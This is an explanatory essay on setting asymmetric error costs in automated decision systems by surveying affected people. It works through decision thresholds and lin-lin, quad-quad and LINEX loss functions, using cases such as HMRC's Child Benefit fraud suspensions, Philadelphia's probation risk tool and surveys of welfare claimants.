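# Surveying affected people to set the error costs in an AI system's objective

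## Error costs, decision thresholds and what a survey would have to supply

An automated system that acts under uncertainty will make mistakes, and its mistakes rarely do equal harm. Designers can allow for this with a loss function, which assigns a cost to each possible error, and build the system to keep the average cost low. The loss is asymmetric if one kind of error costs more than the other. Somebody has to supply these costs, and one proposal is to get them from the affected people, meaning those who bear the consequences of the errors, whether or not they use the system or have heard of it. This would be done by elicitation, which uses structured questions to bring out a person's values. Whether it can work depends on how well people can answer and on exactly what information the system needs, which is less than one might expect.

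Take a system that estimates how likely each welfare claim is to be fraudulent and suspends payment on the suspicious ones. An agency can face the same kind of decision without any AI. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, began using travel records to find claimants who had moved abroad. According to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, immediately suspended the payments and wrote to ask for proof of residence. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border looked like emigrants. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), later told a parliamentary committee that about 23,700 cases had been closed, and that some 14,400 of those claimants were eligible and 9,300 (39%) were not.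 Many of the 9,300 may simply have failed to report a move, so "fraud" is too strong a word for the whole group.

Whether that was a good trade depends on how bad each error is. The counts don't measure this, and neither does an error ratio (how many errors of one kind occur for each error of the other).

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Write c_FP for the cost of a false positive (suspending an honest claim) and c_FN for the cost of a false negative (paying a fraudulent one), and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Suspending does harm only if the claim is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Paying does harm only if the claim is fraudulent, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Suspending is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

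(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ c, where c = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

This c is the decision threshold. If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, c is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and the system should pay a claim that is 80% likely to be fraudulent, because suspending it has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and paying it has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. With equal costs the threshold is 0.5. If a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a wrongful suspension, the threshold drops to 0.1, and the system should suspend many claims that are probably honest. Elkan (2001) pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can likewise be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

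The same arithmetic works on a whole batch. Leaving all of HMRC's closed cases alone would have cost 9,300 × c_FN, and suspending them all cost 14,400 × c_FP, so the suspensions were better than doing nothing only if a wrongful suspension is less than about 0.65 times as bad as a missed ineligible claim. In Northern Ireland, where Marks gives 744 eligible claimants and 82 ineligible ones, anyone defending the suspensions on this basis would have to argue that a missed ineligible claim is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful suspension.

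### One number, with some conditions

Correct decisions are not always free (investigators cost money even when the fraud is real), so the general version gives all four outcomes a cost. In the notation of Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, the first subscript is the decision and the second is the truth:

| | Claim is honest (0) | Claim is fraudulent (1) |
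| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay (0) | C₀₀, correct payment | C₀₁, false negative |
| Suspend (1) | C₁₀, false positive | C₁₁, correct suspension |

The threshold becomes

c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ + C₀₁ − C₀₀ − C₁₁).

The numerator is the extra harm of getting an honest claim wrong rather than right. The denominator adds the extra harm of getting a fraudulent claim wrong rather than right, C₀₁ − C₁₁. Elkan requires both differences to be positive and calls these the "reasonableness" conditions. If the first condition failed, so that suspending an honest claimant did no more harm than paying one, the best policy would be to suspend everybody.

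The four costs determine a single decision threshold. Multiplying every cost by the same positive amount only changes the unit, and adding the same amount to every cost only moves the zero point, so neither changes any decision. Tables that differ in other ways can also share a threshold. For example, costs of 0 for a correct payment, 9 for a wrongful suspension, 2 for a missed fraud and 1 for a correct suspension give 9 / (9 + 2 − 0 − 1) = 0.9, the same as the simple nine-to-one case. Laidlaw and Russell prove the general result that any such table is equivalent to one in which a false positive costs c, a false negative costs 1 − c, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a yes/no decision, a survey therefore has to find only the cost ratio, meaning how many times worse one error is than the other, and not the value of a wrongful suspension in pounds. A system that predicts a quantity, such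 as the size of an overpayment, would need a cost for every size of error.

The costs need a common baseline. Elkan found a baseline error in a well-known set of German credit data, whose cost table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to turning away a good customer, and nothing to correct decisions. The 1 is profit the bank never made, while the 5 is money it lost, so the totals don't match any possible change in the bank's assets. This error happens not to affect the threshold, because the formula uses only the difference in cost between the two decisions for an applicant who would default, and likewise for one who would repay. A survey could easily introduce a baseline error that does change the threshold. If respondents put a wrongful suspension at £1,000 of harm and a missed fraud at £1,000 lost, they might also credit a correct suspension with £1,000 saved. The lost thousand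 and the saved thousand are the same money, and counting it twice lowers the threshold from one half to one third.

A single ratio of error costs is also enough only when cases are alike. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The probability of fraud above which refusing is the better choice is therefore about 0.40 for a $10 purchase and 0.04 for a $1,000 one. Welfare claims vary in the same way, because a suspension that one household barely notices may take most of another's income. The ratio also depends on the action taken. The National Audit Office reports that when HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before suspending any payments. That makes a false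 positive less harmful, so a ratio claimants gave for the old procedure would no longer fit.

### Why "worse" is not enough

Many people would say that cutting off an honest family is worse than paying a cheat. This is an ordinal judgment, which ranks the two errors without specifying how much worse one is. The designer can infer from it only that c is above 0.5, so c could be 0.51 or 0.99. At 0.51, the system would suspend nearly every claim that looks more likely fraudulent than not, while at 0.99 it would suspend almost none of them. To set c, the designer needs a cardinal judgment, which also specifies how much worse one error is than the other.

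Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, gives a definite meaning to how much worse one error is than another. It assigns each outcome a number, called its utility (a cost is a utility with the sign reversed), and ranks uncertain options by their probability-weighted average utility. The unit and zero point of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the ratio between two differences in utility doesn't depend on them. The cost ratio is a ratio of this kind.

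A better way to measure how bad people consider each error is to have them choose between risky options. Laidlaw and Russell describe a common tool, in which a researcher asks people to choose between a lottery and a guaranteed payoff, or between two lotteries, and varies the terms. For welfare claims, one could ask a person whether to suspend a claim that is 60% likely to be fraudulent, then one that is 70% likely, and so on. The probability at which the person switches from paying to suspending is c, and somebody who switches at 90% considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a missed fraud. The series of answers yields a cardinal number, even though each answer alone is ordinal.

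Because the theory averages costs, it treats ten thousand wrongful suspensions as exactly ten thousand times as bad as one, which respondents may reject. It also cannot represent the view that a state must never knowingly risk an innocent family's income, whatever the odds. A person who holds that view has no finite ratio to report, so any ratio they give would be an artifact of the survey.

### Who sets the number now

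Often nobody sets the error costs explicitly. Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which counts all errors alike. Elkan notes that in the yes/no case they therefore use an implicit threshold of 0.5. With more than two classes, the usual rule is to pick the most probable one. *What should AI see?* (2022) describes how to choose the class with the lowest expected cost of confusion instead, and draws on public opinion for the costs.

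In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) argues that a network can safely treat all errors alike if it only reports probabilities to the rest of a system, but that this becomes dangerous when its output becomes an action, such as posting a label on someone's photograph. In 2015 the software engineer Jacky Alciné complained on Twitter that Google Photos had labelled him and a friend, both of them Black, as gorillas. Russell says it is unclear exactly how the error happened, but "almost certain" that Google's algorithm minimised a fixed loss function with an equal cost for every error, so that mistaking a person for a gorilla counted the same as confusing two breeds of terrier. He infers this from how people normally built such systems. It is hard to believe that anyone at Google would have chosen equal costs if asked, though unequal costs would have made the label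 rarer, not impossible.

Google could hardly have written down all the costs, either, because thousands of labels can be confused in millions of ways. Russell would have the algorithm stay uncertain about the costs, decline to label some images, and occasionally ask the designer which of two errors is worse. This isn't enough for a system that suspends welfare payments. The answer ranks the errors without measuring how much worse one is, and it comes from the designer rather than from anyone in Alciné's position.

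HMRC's number resulted from a staffing problem. The National Audit Office found that staff in the pilot first checked payroll records for signs of continuing work in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost money. For the rollout, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned on, thought the check too complicated for temporary staff, and moved it to the end of the process. The auditors found no proper consideration of how much risk the department was willing to accept. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* reports that the head of the audit office said afterwards that HMRC "did not strike the right balance" between detecting fraud and error and managing the effects on claimants. A right balance implies a cost ratio, and nothing in the audit suggests that HMRC had one. Software to apply such a ratio is available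 in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, which has a tool that tunes a threshold to whatever costs the user enters.

### When an answer is usable

To be useful, a survey answer must first identify the cost ratio, and answers to many natural questions don't. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine that person, so asking about the case doesn't show how anyone weighs freedom against public health. People disagree about quarantining a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, so their answers to that question are informative. Asking whether the state should stop paying proven fraudsters is uninformative in the same way as asking about the traveller with the negative test.

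The answer must also be stable. If the same person answers nine to one on Monday and two to one on Friday, or gives those different ratios when the survey's wording changes from "claimants" to "families", the threshold moves between 0.9 and 0.67 for reasons unrelated to harm.

It must reflect the people affected, and officials' guesses are a poor substitute. HMRC's own assessment, the National Audit Office reports, was that eligible claimants would face a small administrative burden. Claimants told the press about sudden loss of income, demands for repayment and the stress of proving their case, some of them with a 14-page letter containing over 70 questions. The department's accounts are no better a guide. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation, which comes to about 22 pence for each eligible claimant in the exercise, against roughly £6,450 protected for each ineligible one.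 An agency that took its error costs from those books would suspend almost anyone. (Taxpayers bear the cost of missed fraud, so claimants are not the only affected people.)

Finally, the survey's answer must be precise enough to improve decisions, which takes less precision than it might seem. If the costs are scaled to add up to one, the expected cost of suspending a claim exceeds that of paying it by (1 − p)c − p(1 − c) = c − p. The expected cost of a wrong decision, relative to the right one, is therefore the distance between the claim's probability and the true threshold. Suppose the true ratio is 9:1, a threshold of 0.9, and a survey gives 4:1, a threshold of 0.8. The system then wrongly suspends claims between 0.8 and 0.9, at a cost of at most 0.1 each. The default threshold of 0.5 wrongly suspends everything from 0.5 to 0.9, at up to 0.4 each. If claims were spread evenly over the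 probabilities, the default would do sixteen times as much avoidable harm as the mistaken survey. If nearly all of them were between 0.8 and 0.9, the survey would improve very little on the default. Precision matters most when the two errors are close in cost. Changing the ratio from 1:1 to 2:1 moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67, while changing it from 50:1 to 100:1 moves the threshold only from 0.98 to 0.99.

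All of this assumes that p is accurate, and a survey about costs cannot correct it if it isn't. Elkan warns that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and suggests finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired threshold. In HMRC's pilot, 54% of the investigated matches proved ineligible, by the National Audit Office's estimate. In the first rollout, after the changes to the checks, the figure was 38%. An agency that used the pilot's figure for the rollout would have overestimated the probability that a match was ineligible, whatever claimants had told it about the costs.

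## Choosing the form of the loss function

A system that predicts a quantity can be wrong by any amount in either direction, so a survey can't cover every possible error. The usual solution is to assume a loss function with a simple shape and ask respondents only for the numbers needed to specify it. Econometricians have used such functions for decades, mostly to forecast prices and output.

Suppose the agency also predicts each claimant's income for the coming month and pays benefit accordingly. If the prediction is too high, the claimant gets too little money and may miss the rent. If it is too low, the claimant gets too much and the agency takes back the excess later, which is unpleasant but, we assume, less harmful. Let y be the actual income, ŷ the prediction and e = y − ŷ the error, so that e is negative when the prediction is too high.

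The default in statistics is to make the cost proportional to the squared error, e², which treats £100 too high and £100 too low as equally bad. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted 2001), the econometrician Clive Granger argued that real costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and often aren't symmetric. He suggested adding a constant to the ordinary forecast, which he considered useful but not optimal.

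### What "best" means

An agency can't avoid choosing a loss function by asking its engineers for the most accurate predictions, because that request has no definite meaning until someone decides how to score errors. Gneiting (2009) showed this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* by simulating 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and scoring three forecasters. The statistician knew how the simulation worked and predicted the true mean each day, while the optimist always predicted 5 and the pessimist always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist scored best when each error counted as a fraction of the forecast.

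Nothing is wrong with the statistician. Squared error rewards the mean of the possible outcomes and absolute error rewards the median, which in this simulation was less than half the mean. A fourth forecaster, who knew each scoring rule in advance and chose predictions to suit it, matched the statistician on squared error and beat all three on the others. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a prediction has to name either the loss function or the target quantity, such as the mean or a particular percentile. (Not every target will do. He proves that no loss function makes the average of the worst cases, a popular measure of financial risk, the best prediction.)

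Organisations often skip this step. Gneiting cites three surveys of businesses, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents judged forecasts by absolute percentage error. This measure divides each error by the actual value and tends to favour severe under-prediction. A welfare agency that ranked its income models this way would favour low predictions without anyone deciding to do so.

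### Lin-lin loss and the 20th percentile

The simplest asymmetric curve is a V with one arm steeper than the other. Econometricians call it lin-lin, because the cost is linear in the size of the error on each side:

L(e) = c_under × e, if the prediction is too low (e > 0)

L(e) = c_over × |e|, if it is too high or exactly right (e ≤ 0).

To find the best prediction, imagine raising ŷ by one pound. Let F(ŷ) be the probability that the claimant's income turns out to be at or below ŷ. In that case the prediction was already high enough, and the extra pound costs c_over. Otherwise the prediction was too low, and the extra pound saves c_under. Raising the prediction pays until the two balance:

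c_over × F(ŷ) = c_under × (1 − F(ŷ)),

which rearranges to

F(ŷ) = c_under / (c_under + c_over).

*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) derives the same condition by differentiating the expected loss. The best prediction is therefore a quantile, the value below which the outcome falls with a given probability. If over-predicting income costs four times as much per pound as under-predicting it, that probability is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the system should predict the 20th percentile. For a claimant whose income is equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £1,000, the 20th percentile is £200, although the average is £500. If the two costs are equal, the system should predict the median.

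The formula resembles the one for the decision threshold, and *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) explains why. For any amount θ, a prediction of earnings implies a yes or no answer to whether the claimant will earn more than θ. If the system predicts £600 and the claimant earns £500, that answer is a false positive for every θ from £500 up to £600. If the system predicts £400, it is a false negative for every θ from £400 up to £500. Lin-lin loss adds up these errors, weighting every θ equally and the two kinds of error four to one in the example.

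Ehm and colleagues show that the same quantile remains a best prediction however one weights the values of θ, as long as no weight is negative. An agency could put most of the weight near the income at which benefit stops, where a small error does a lot of harm, and the 20th percentile would still be a best prediction. So respondents only have to hold that the ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error is the same at every θ. They don't have to believe that harm is proportional to the error in pounds.

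This also helps an agency choose between two models that both predict the 20th percentile. The agency can plot each model's average cost at every θ, in what Ehm and colleagues call a Murphy diagram. A model with a lower average cost at every θ is better under any weighting. If the curves cross, someone has to decide which incomes matter more.

### Quad-quad loss

Harm may also grow faster than the error. A household might absorb a £20 shortfall and be unable to absorb £400. Quad-quad loss allows for this by squaring the error on both sides:

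L(e) = c_under × e² if e > 0, and c_over × e² if e ≤ 0.

The best prediction is now an expectile, which balances amounts of error rather than probabilities. It is the value of ŷ at which

c_over × E[amount by which ŷ is too high] = c_under × E[amount by which ŷ is too low],

where E means the average over all possible incomes and an error in the other direction counts as zero. For the claimant with an income between £0 and £1,000, a four-to-one ratio gives £333 rather than £200. An expectile also responds to how extreme the extremes are. If the claimant's best months became even better, the 20th percentile would stay where it was and the expectile would rise.

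Some people's answers will fit neither a linear nor a quadratic loss, because the harm they describe accelerates as errors grow, then increases at a constant rate. Huber loss has this shape. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats the losses for quantiles and expectiles as its two limiting cases. Respondents would have to supply the ratio of harm between overestimates and underestimates, and the size of error at which harm stops accelerating.

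### LINEX loss and deliberate bias

The economist Hal Varian introduced a third curve in 1975, for property valuation. It is called LINEX because it is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other:

L(e) = b × (exp(ae) − ae − 1), with b > 0 and a ≠ 0.

Here b only sets the unit. The sign of a determines which direction of error is worse, and for income it should be negative, so that the loss from over-prediction grows exponentially. The size of a determines how quickly the two sides diverge. Zellner (1986) points out in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* that the curve is close to ordinary squared error when a is close to zero.

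Suppose the claimant's possible incomes follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The average of exp(ay) is then exp(aμ + a²σ²/2), so the expected loss is

b × [exp(a(μ − ŷ) + a²σ²/2) − a(μ − ŷ) − 1].

Setting the derivative with respect to ŷ to zero makes the exponential equal to 1, so its exponent must be 0. Hence

ŷ = μ + aσ²/2.

With a negative a, the best prediction is below the mean. (Zellner measures the error as forecast minus actual, which reverses the sign and gives μ − aσ²/2. A designer who took a from one paper and the formula from another would push predictions in the harmful direction.)

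The bias is deliberate and correct. Zellner showed that a rational forecaster with LINEX loss would make the systematic errors that earlier work had taken as evidence of economic forecasters' irrationality. Likewise, an auditor who finds that a welfare agency's predicted incomes are on average below the actual ones would have to know what loss function the agency meant to use before judging this a fault.

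The right amount of bias grows with uncertainty. Consider one claimant with steady work, whose income has a standard deviation (σ) of £50, and another with irregular shifts and a σ of £200. Suppose respondents consider a prediction £400 too high four times as bad as one £400 too low. All three curves can match that answer, with a ≈ −0.0051 per pound for LINEX. For lin-lin and quad-quad loss, Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, tabulate the adjustments under a normal distribution, which at four to one are 0.842σ and 0.549σ. The system should then predict below the mean by these amounts:

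| Form | Steady income (σ = £50) | Irregular income (σ = £200) | Harm of £1,000 too high, relative to £400 too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin-lin | £42 | £168 | 2.5 times |
| Quad-quad | £27 | £110 | 6.25 times |
| LINEX | £6 | £102 | about 34 times |

The last column is worth showing to respondents, because someone who gave a sensible answer about £400 may not accept that £1,000 is 34 times worse, in which case LINEX is the wrong curve.

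Granger's constant adjustment works only if everyone's income is equally uncertain. Christoffersen and Diebold show that under LINEX loss a constant adjustment can be worse than none when uncertainty is low. If half the claimants had steady incomes and half had irregular ones, an adjustment based on their average variance would lower every prediction by about £54. For the claimants with steady incomes, the expected LINEX loss would then be about 1.8 times what it would be with no adjustment.

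### What respondents have to supply

Respondents need to supply only one number for each of the three curves, because the overall scale doesn't affect the best prediction. For lin-lin and quad-quad, that number is the cost ratio. The designer could ask respondents to compare a procedure that predicts income £400 too high for 10 claimants in 100 with one that predicts it £400 too low for a larger number, and to say how large that number must be for the two to be equally bad. An answer of 40 means that predicting £400 too high is four times as bad as predicting £400 too low. The same question works for LINEX, but its ratio changes with the size of the error, so the designer has to choose a to give the respondents' ratio at £400.

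The two errors in the question should be the same size. If the designer instead asks how large an under-prediction would be as bad as an over-prediction of £100, they have to know the form of the loss function before they can interpret the answer. An answer of £400 means a cost ratio of 4 under lin-lin loss but 16 under quad-quad loss.

Choosing the form takes two more questions. The first repeats the comparison at £100. If the ratio is still four to one, lin-lin and quad-quad both remain possible, but if it drops to about 1.4 to one, LINEX fits better. The second question is how much worse it is to be £400 too high than £200 too high. An answer of twice as bad suggests lin-lin, and four times as bad suggests quad-quad.

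Cain and Janssen tried something close to this with a single estate agent. In long discussions, the agent estimated the typical loss from a series of assumed valuation errors, and the researchers fitted all three curves to the answers. Overvaluing a house came out about one and a half times as bad as undervaluing it (1.475 under lin-lin, 1.441 under quad-quad). For a fairly typical house with a mean predicted price of $111,195, the curves gave reductions of $2,030 (lin-lin), $1,211 (quad-quad) and $740 (LINEX). The agent found all three plausible, though the two smaller ones seemed a little low. It's encouraging that one person could supply the numbers, but the agent was estimating financial losses in a familiar trade, and a claimant judging degrees of hardship has a harder task. The agent's answers also didn't establish which curve was right, even though the largest reduction was nearly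 three times the smallest.

Dixit, Holan and Wikle (2024), in *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data*, explain why the asymmetry of a LINEX loss can't be set by trying many parameter values and keeping the one with the lowest loss. This method always selects a value close to zero, because such a value makes the loss small for every error. They know of no general recommendation for choosing the parameter, and consider expert elicitation an excellent strategy where the expertise exists. They instead choose the parameter by balancing the sizes and frequencies of positive and negative errors. That may be reasonable for house prices, but it doesn't account for how much harm an error does.

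### When costs depend on the person

So far the cost has depended only on the error, but *Loss Functions* (International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, 2008) notes that it can also depend on when the prediction is made and on the actual outcome. A £100 error is worse in the week the rent is due, and worse for someone who earned £300 than for someone who earned £900.

Some relevant circumstances are known in advance, such as savings or the number of children. If both kinds of error hurt a family with children twice as much, the best prediction for that family doesn't change, because the ratio is the same. If savings make a shortfall easier to bear, so that the ratio drops from four to one to two to one, the best prediction under lin-lin loss moves from the 20th percentile to the 33rd. A survey should therefore describe particular households and ask for the ratio in each, and not just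 ask who suffers most. (The overall severity does matter when a designer trains one imperfect model for everybody, since the model then trades one household's errors against another's.)

A weight that depends on the actual income is different, because the system doesn't know that income when it makes the prediction. Gneiting proves that when the loss is multiplied by such a weight, the best prediction is the same quantile or expectile of a reweighted distribution. To get that distribution, one multiplies the probability of each outcome by its weight and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose errors count double for anyone whose income turns out to be below £500. For the claimant whose income is equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £1,000, the lower half of the range then has two thirds of the weighted probability, and the 20th percentile drops from £200 to £150. To set the weight,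 respondents would have to say how much worse the same error is at a low income than at a high one.

### When a simple form is good enough

Cain and Janssen calculated what the estate agent would lose by ignoring the asymmetry and using the plain mean. The expected loss was only about 3% above the minimum under lin-lin, 2% under quad-quad and 1% under LINEX. Such small increases make the long discussions hard to justify when the asymmetry is 1.5 to 1.

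At a ratio of four to one, however, the same formulas show that using the mean raises the expected loss by 43% under lin-lin and 33% under quad-quad, still with a normal distribution. Mistaking one form for the other raises it by only about 5% if the designer assumes quad-quad and the truth is lin-lin, and about 8% in the reverse case. Getting the ratio somewhat wrong has an even smaller effect. Under lin-lin, using three to one when the true ratio is four to one raises the expected loss by about 1.5%.

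LINEX is the riskier assumption. For the claimant with a steady income, assuming LINEX barely changes the prediction, and if the true loss function is lin-lin, the expected loss is about 30% above the minimum. So it makes sense to devote most of a survey to the ratio, and to ask about a second size of error before considering LINEX. The choice between lin-lin and quad-quad can usually wait, although it matters more when incomes are far from normally distributed. For the claimant whose income could be anything from £0 to £1,000, wrongly assuming quad-quad raises the expected loss by 11% rather than 5%.

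The agency can also postpone the choice of form if its system produces a full probability distribution for each claimant's income. In *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, Granger (1999) argues that forecasters generally need to supply the whole distribution, because the mean is the best prediction only in a very limited class of situations. If the agency has stored only one predicted income per claimant, it can't work out the 20th percentile when the survey results come in.

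## Choosing whom to ask

When the agency mispredicts a claimant's income, the claimant either gets too little money now or owes a debt later. The same person could face either error, so they can weigh one against the other. With suspected fraud, the two errors fall on different people. A wrongful suspension costs an honest claimant the money for food and rent, while taxpayers share the cost of a missed fraud and most never notice it. The choice of respondents can therefore decide the survey's result. Suppose claimants consider a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a missed fraud, and taxpayers consider the two equally bad. The threshold for suspending a claim is then a 90% probability of fraud if the agency surveys claimants and 50% if it surveys taxpayers. At a 70% probability of fraud, the agency would pay the claim in the first case and suspend it in the second.

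Honest claimants know best what a suspension does to a household. Taxpayers pay for missed fraud, and so do other claimants if the budget is fixed. The general public includes both groups, along with people who will claim benefits later. Caseworkers and officials see many cases of each error and have to run whatever system results. (Medical researchers face a similar choice between patients who have had a treatment and patients who have only read about it.)

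These groups overlap, since claimants pay taxes too, and not all claimants are honest. Of the people whose Child Benefit cases HMRC had closed, 39% were ineligible, so a survey of everyone it suspended would include many people who gain when the agency misses a case. They can describe losing an income as well as anyone, but they have a stake in how seriously the agency treats missed cases.

### Officials

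In practice, agencies tend to ask their own officials. Philadelphia's probation department, for example, uses a machine learning tool to sort people starting probation into high, moderate and low risk, and it supervises the high-risk group most closely. A false negative is someone the tool rates too low who then commits a serious crime, and a false positive is someone the department supervises intensively without good reason. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013), the department decided that a false negative was 2.6 times as costly as a false positive. Geoffrey Barnes, one of the tool's developers, argued that the agency's leaders should make this decision, not statisticians, because the leaders have "to live with the consequences of any error". However, people on probation and victims of crime live with those consequences more directly.

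The ratios differ greatly from one forecast to another. Seed (2009) reports in *The use of cost information when defining critical values* that, for murder, the same department treated a false negative as ten times as costly as a false positive. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) uses eight to one in the same direction for violent crime. Berk and Elzarka (2019) report in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* that the officials in charge provisionally chose one to one for a tool to advise on releasing people after an arrest. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) treats wrongly predicting a missed hearing as twice as costly as failing to predict one, and calls this an illustration that is "broadly consistent with stakeholder preferences". If these are true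 cost ratios, an agency should act on a 9% chance of murder but wait for a 67% chance of a missed hearing. Much of that difference is reasonable, because a murder is far worse than a missed hearing.

Officials are easy to reach, can answer follow-up questions and know what the agency is able to carry out. But knowing the agency's limits can distort the cost ratio they give. In Philadelphia, officials spent weeks examining caseloads and staffing before deciding that about 15% of people on probation should count as high risk. A ratio that has to fit such a quota depends partly on how many probation officers the department employs. Officials also get blamed more for underestimating a dangerous person than for supervising a harmless one too closely, which rarely makes the news. Popp (2017), in *Black Box Justice*, a profile of Berk, describes a parolee who killed four people in 2010 and notes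 that such cases can push decision-makers into locking up people who pose no danger.

It is also unclear what the officials' numbers measure. Berk and Elzarka define the cost ratio by counting errors, so that an algorithm with 500 false negatives and 250 false positives treats a false positive as twice as costly as a false negative. But that is a ratio of errors, and Seed uses the murder forecasts to show how far it can differ from a ratio of costs. If a false negative was ten times as costly as a false positive, the department should have classed anyone with at least a 1 in 11 chance of being charged with murder or attempted murder as high risk. The model's developers instead took its roughly ten false positives per false negative as confirmation of the ratio. On 33,190 test cases, the model made 2,193 false positives and 198 false negatives. Counting each false positive as 1 and each false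 negative as 10, these errors cost 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173. Classing everybody as low risk would have missed all 348 cases that led to such a charge, but cost only 3,480.

By the department's own ratio, the tool did more harm than having no tool. Seed, who was not recommending that policy, suggests that the ratio may have been too low. Or officials may have been thinking about how many false alarms they would accept for each missed murder, rather than how much worse a missed murder is than a false alarm.

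Berk (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*, expects political and legislative processes to settle these trade-offs and does not think experts can. Berk and Elzarka mention city councils and stakeholder committees as possible venues but leave open who should sit on them. The choice of members matters because different groups "might well arrive at different cost ratios" (*Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, 2021). Researchers can also ask the public directly, as Kang and Wu did with 575 Americans in *False positives vs. false negatives* (2023).

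### Can other people answer for claimants?

If taxpayers and officials could predict claimants' answers, it would matter much less whom the agency asked. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested such predictions in three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain.

The first surveyed 987 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and ethnicity, about 20% of whom were receiving welfare benefits. Respondents were told that public servants took eight weeks to decide a benefit application. Each respondent then considered 36 versions of an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections, and rated each version from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered for themselves, and the rest answered from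 the other group's point of view, with welfare recipients answering as non-recipients and vice versa.

For people answering for themselves, saving a week made up for about 2.4% more wrongful rejections. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the AI in all 36 versions, by 5.9 points on average and by as much as 12.8. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points. That is slightly more than the real difference between the groups, so they in effect predicted that claimants would feel much as they did. Claimants did little better, underestimating non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points on average.

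The second study surveyed 1,462 people in Britain about Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes that about half the respondents were receiving. As an incentive to try harder, those guessing the other group's answers earned three pence for each guess within five points of that group's average. Claimants were again less willing than non-claimants to use AI, by 5.7 points. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness, by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses were only 0.9 points too low, which could easily be chance. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew current claimants or expected to claim soon.

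In the third study, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between 30 pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and in wrongful rejections. Claimants gave wrongful rejections 9% less weight than non-claimants did, even though claimants are the ones at risk, and they gave speed 51% less weight. They would therefore accept only 0.2% more wrongful rejections for each 1% cut in waiting time, against 0.3% for non-claimants. Non-claimants again misjudged claimants, overestimating how much they cared about both speed and accuracy. But claimants also badly underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy. So all three studies support the finding that non-claimants are poor stand-ins for claimants, while the evidence that claimants understand non-claimants well comes mainly from the British study.

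In all three studies, saving 1% of the waiting time made up for about 0.2% more wrongful rejections. Saving a week made up for 5% more in Britain, twice the American figure, but the British wait was four weeks rather than eight. It is less clear how respondents understood "5% more". The third study defined 10% more as a rise from 30% of applicants to 33%, but Dong and colleagues report the first two studies in percentage points, which would make it a rise from 30% to 40%. A designer would have to resolve this before using the number in a loss function.

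A fraud system would also need other numbers, because respondents in these studies weighed wrongful rejections against time, not against missed fraud. The 0-to-100 ratings also combine attitudes to the AI's errors with attitudes to AI itself. In one version of the British study, the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, but respondents still slightly preferred the humans, with an average rating of 45.4, where 50 would mean no preference. Telling people they could appeal to a public servant made no significant difference. An error cost can't represent this preference for humans, because the AI in that version made no extra errors.

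### The public's own claim

The wider public pays for the benefits, and many of its members will need them one day. These are stronger reasons to survey it than its ability to speak for claimants. Dong and colleagues add that people who lose trust in one agency's AI also lose trust in AI at other agencies, so a badly set threshold could damage services that non-claimants use. A threshold is also public policy, and an agency that set it by polling only claimants would have trouble defending it to everyone else.

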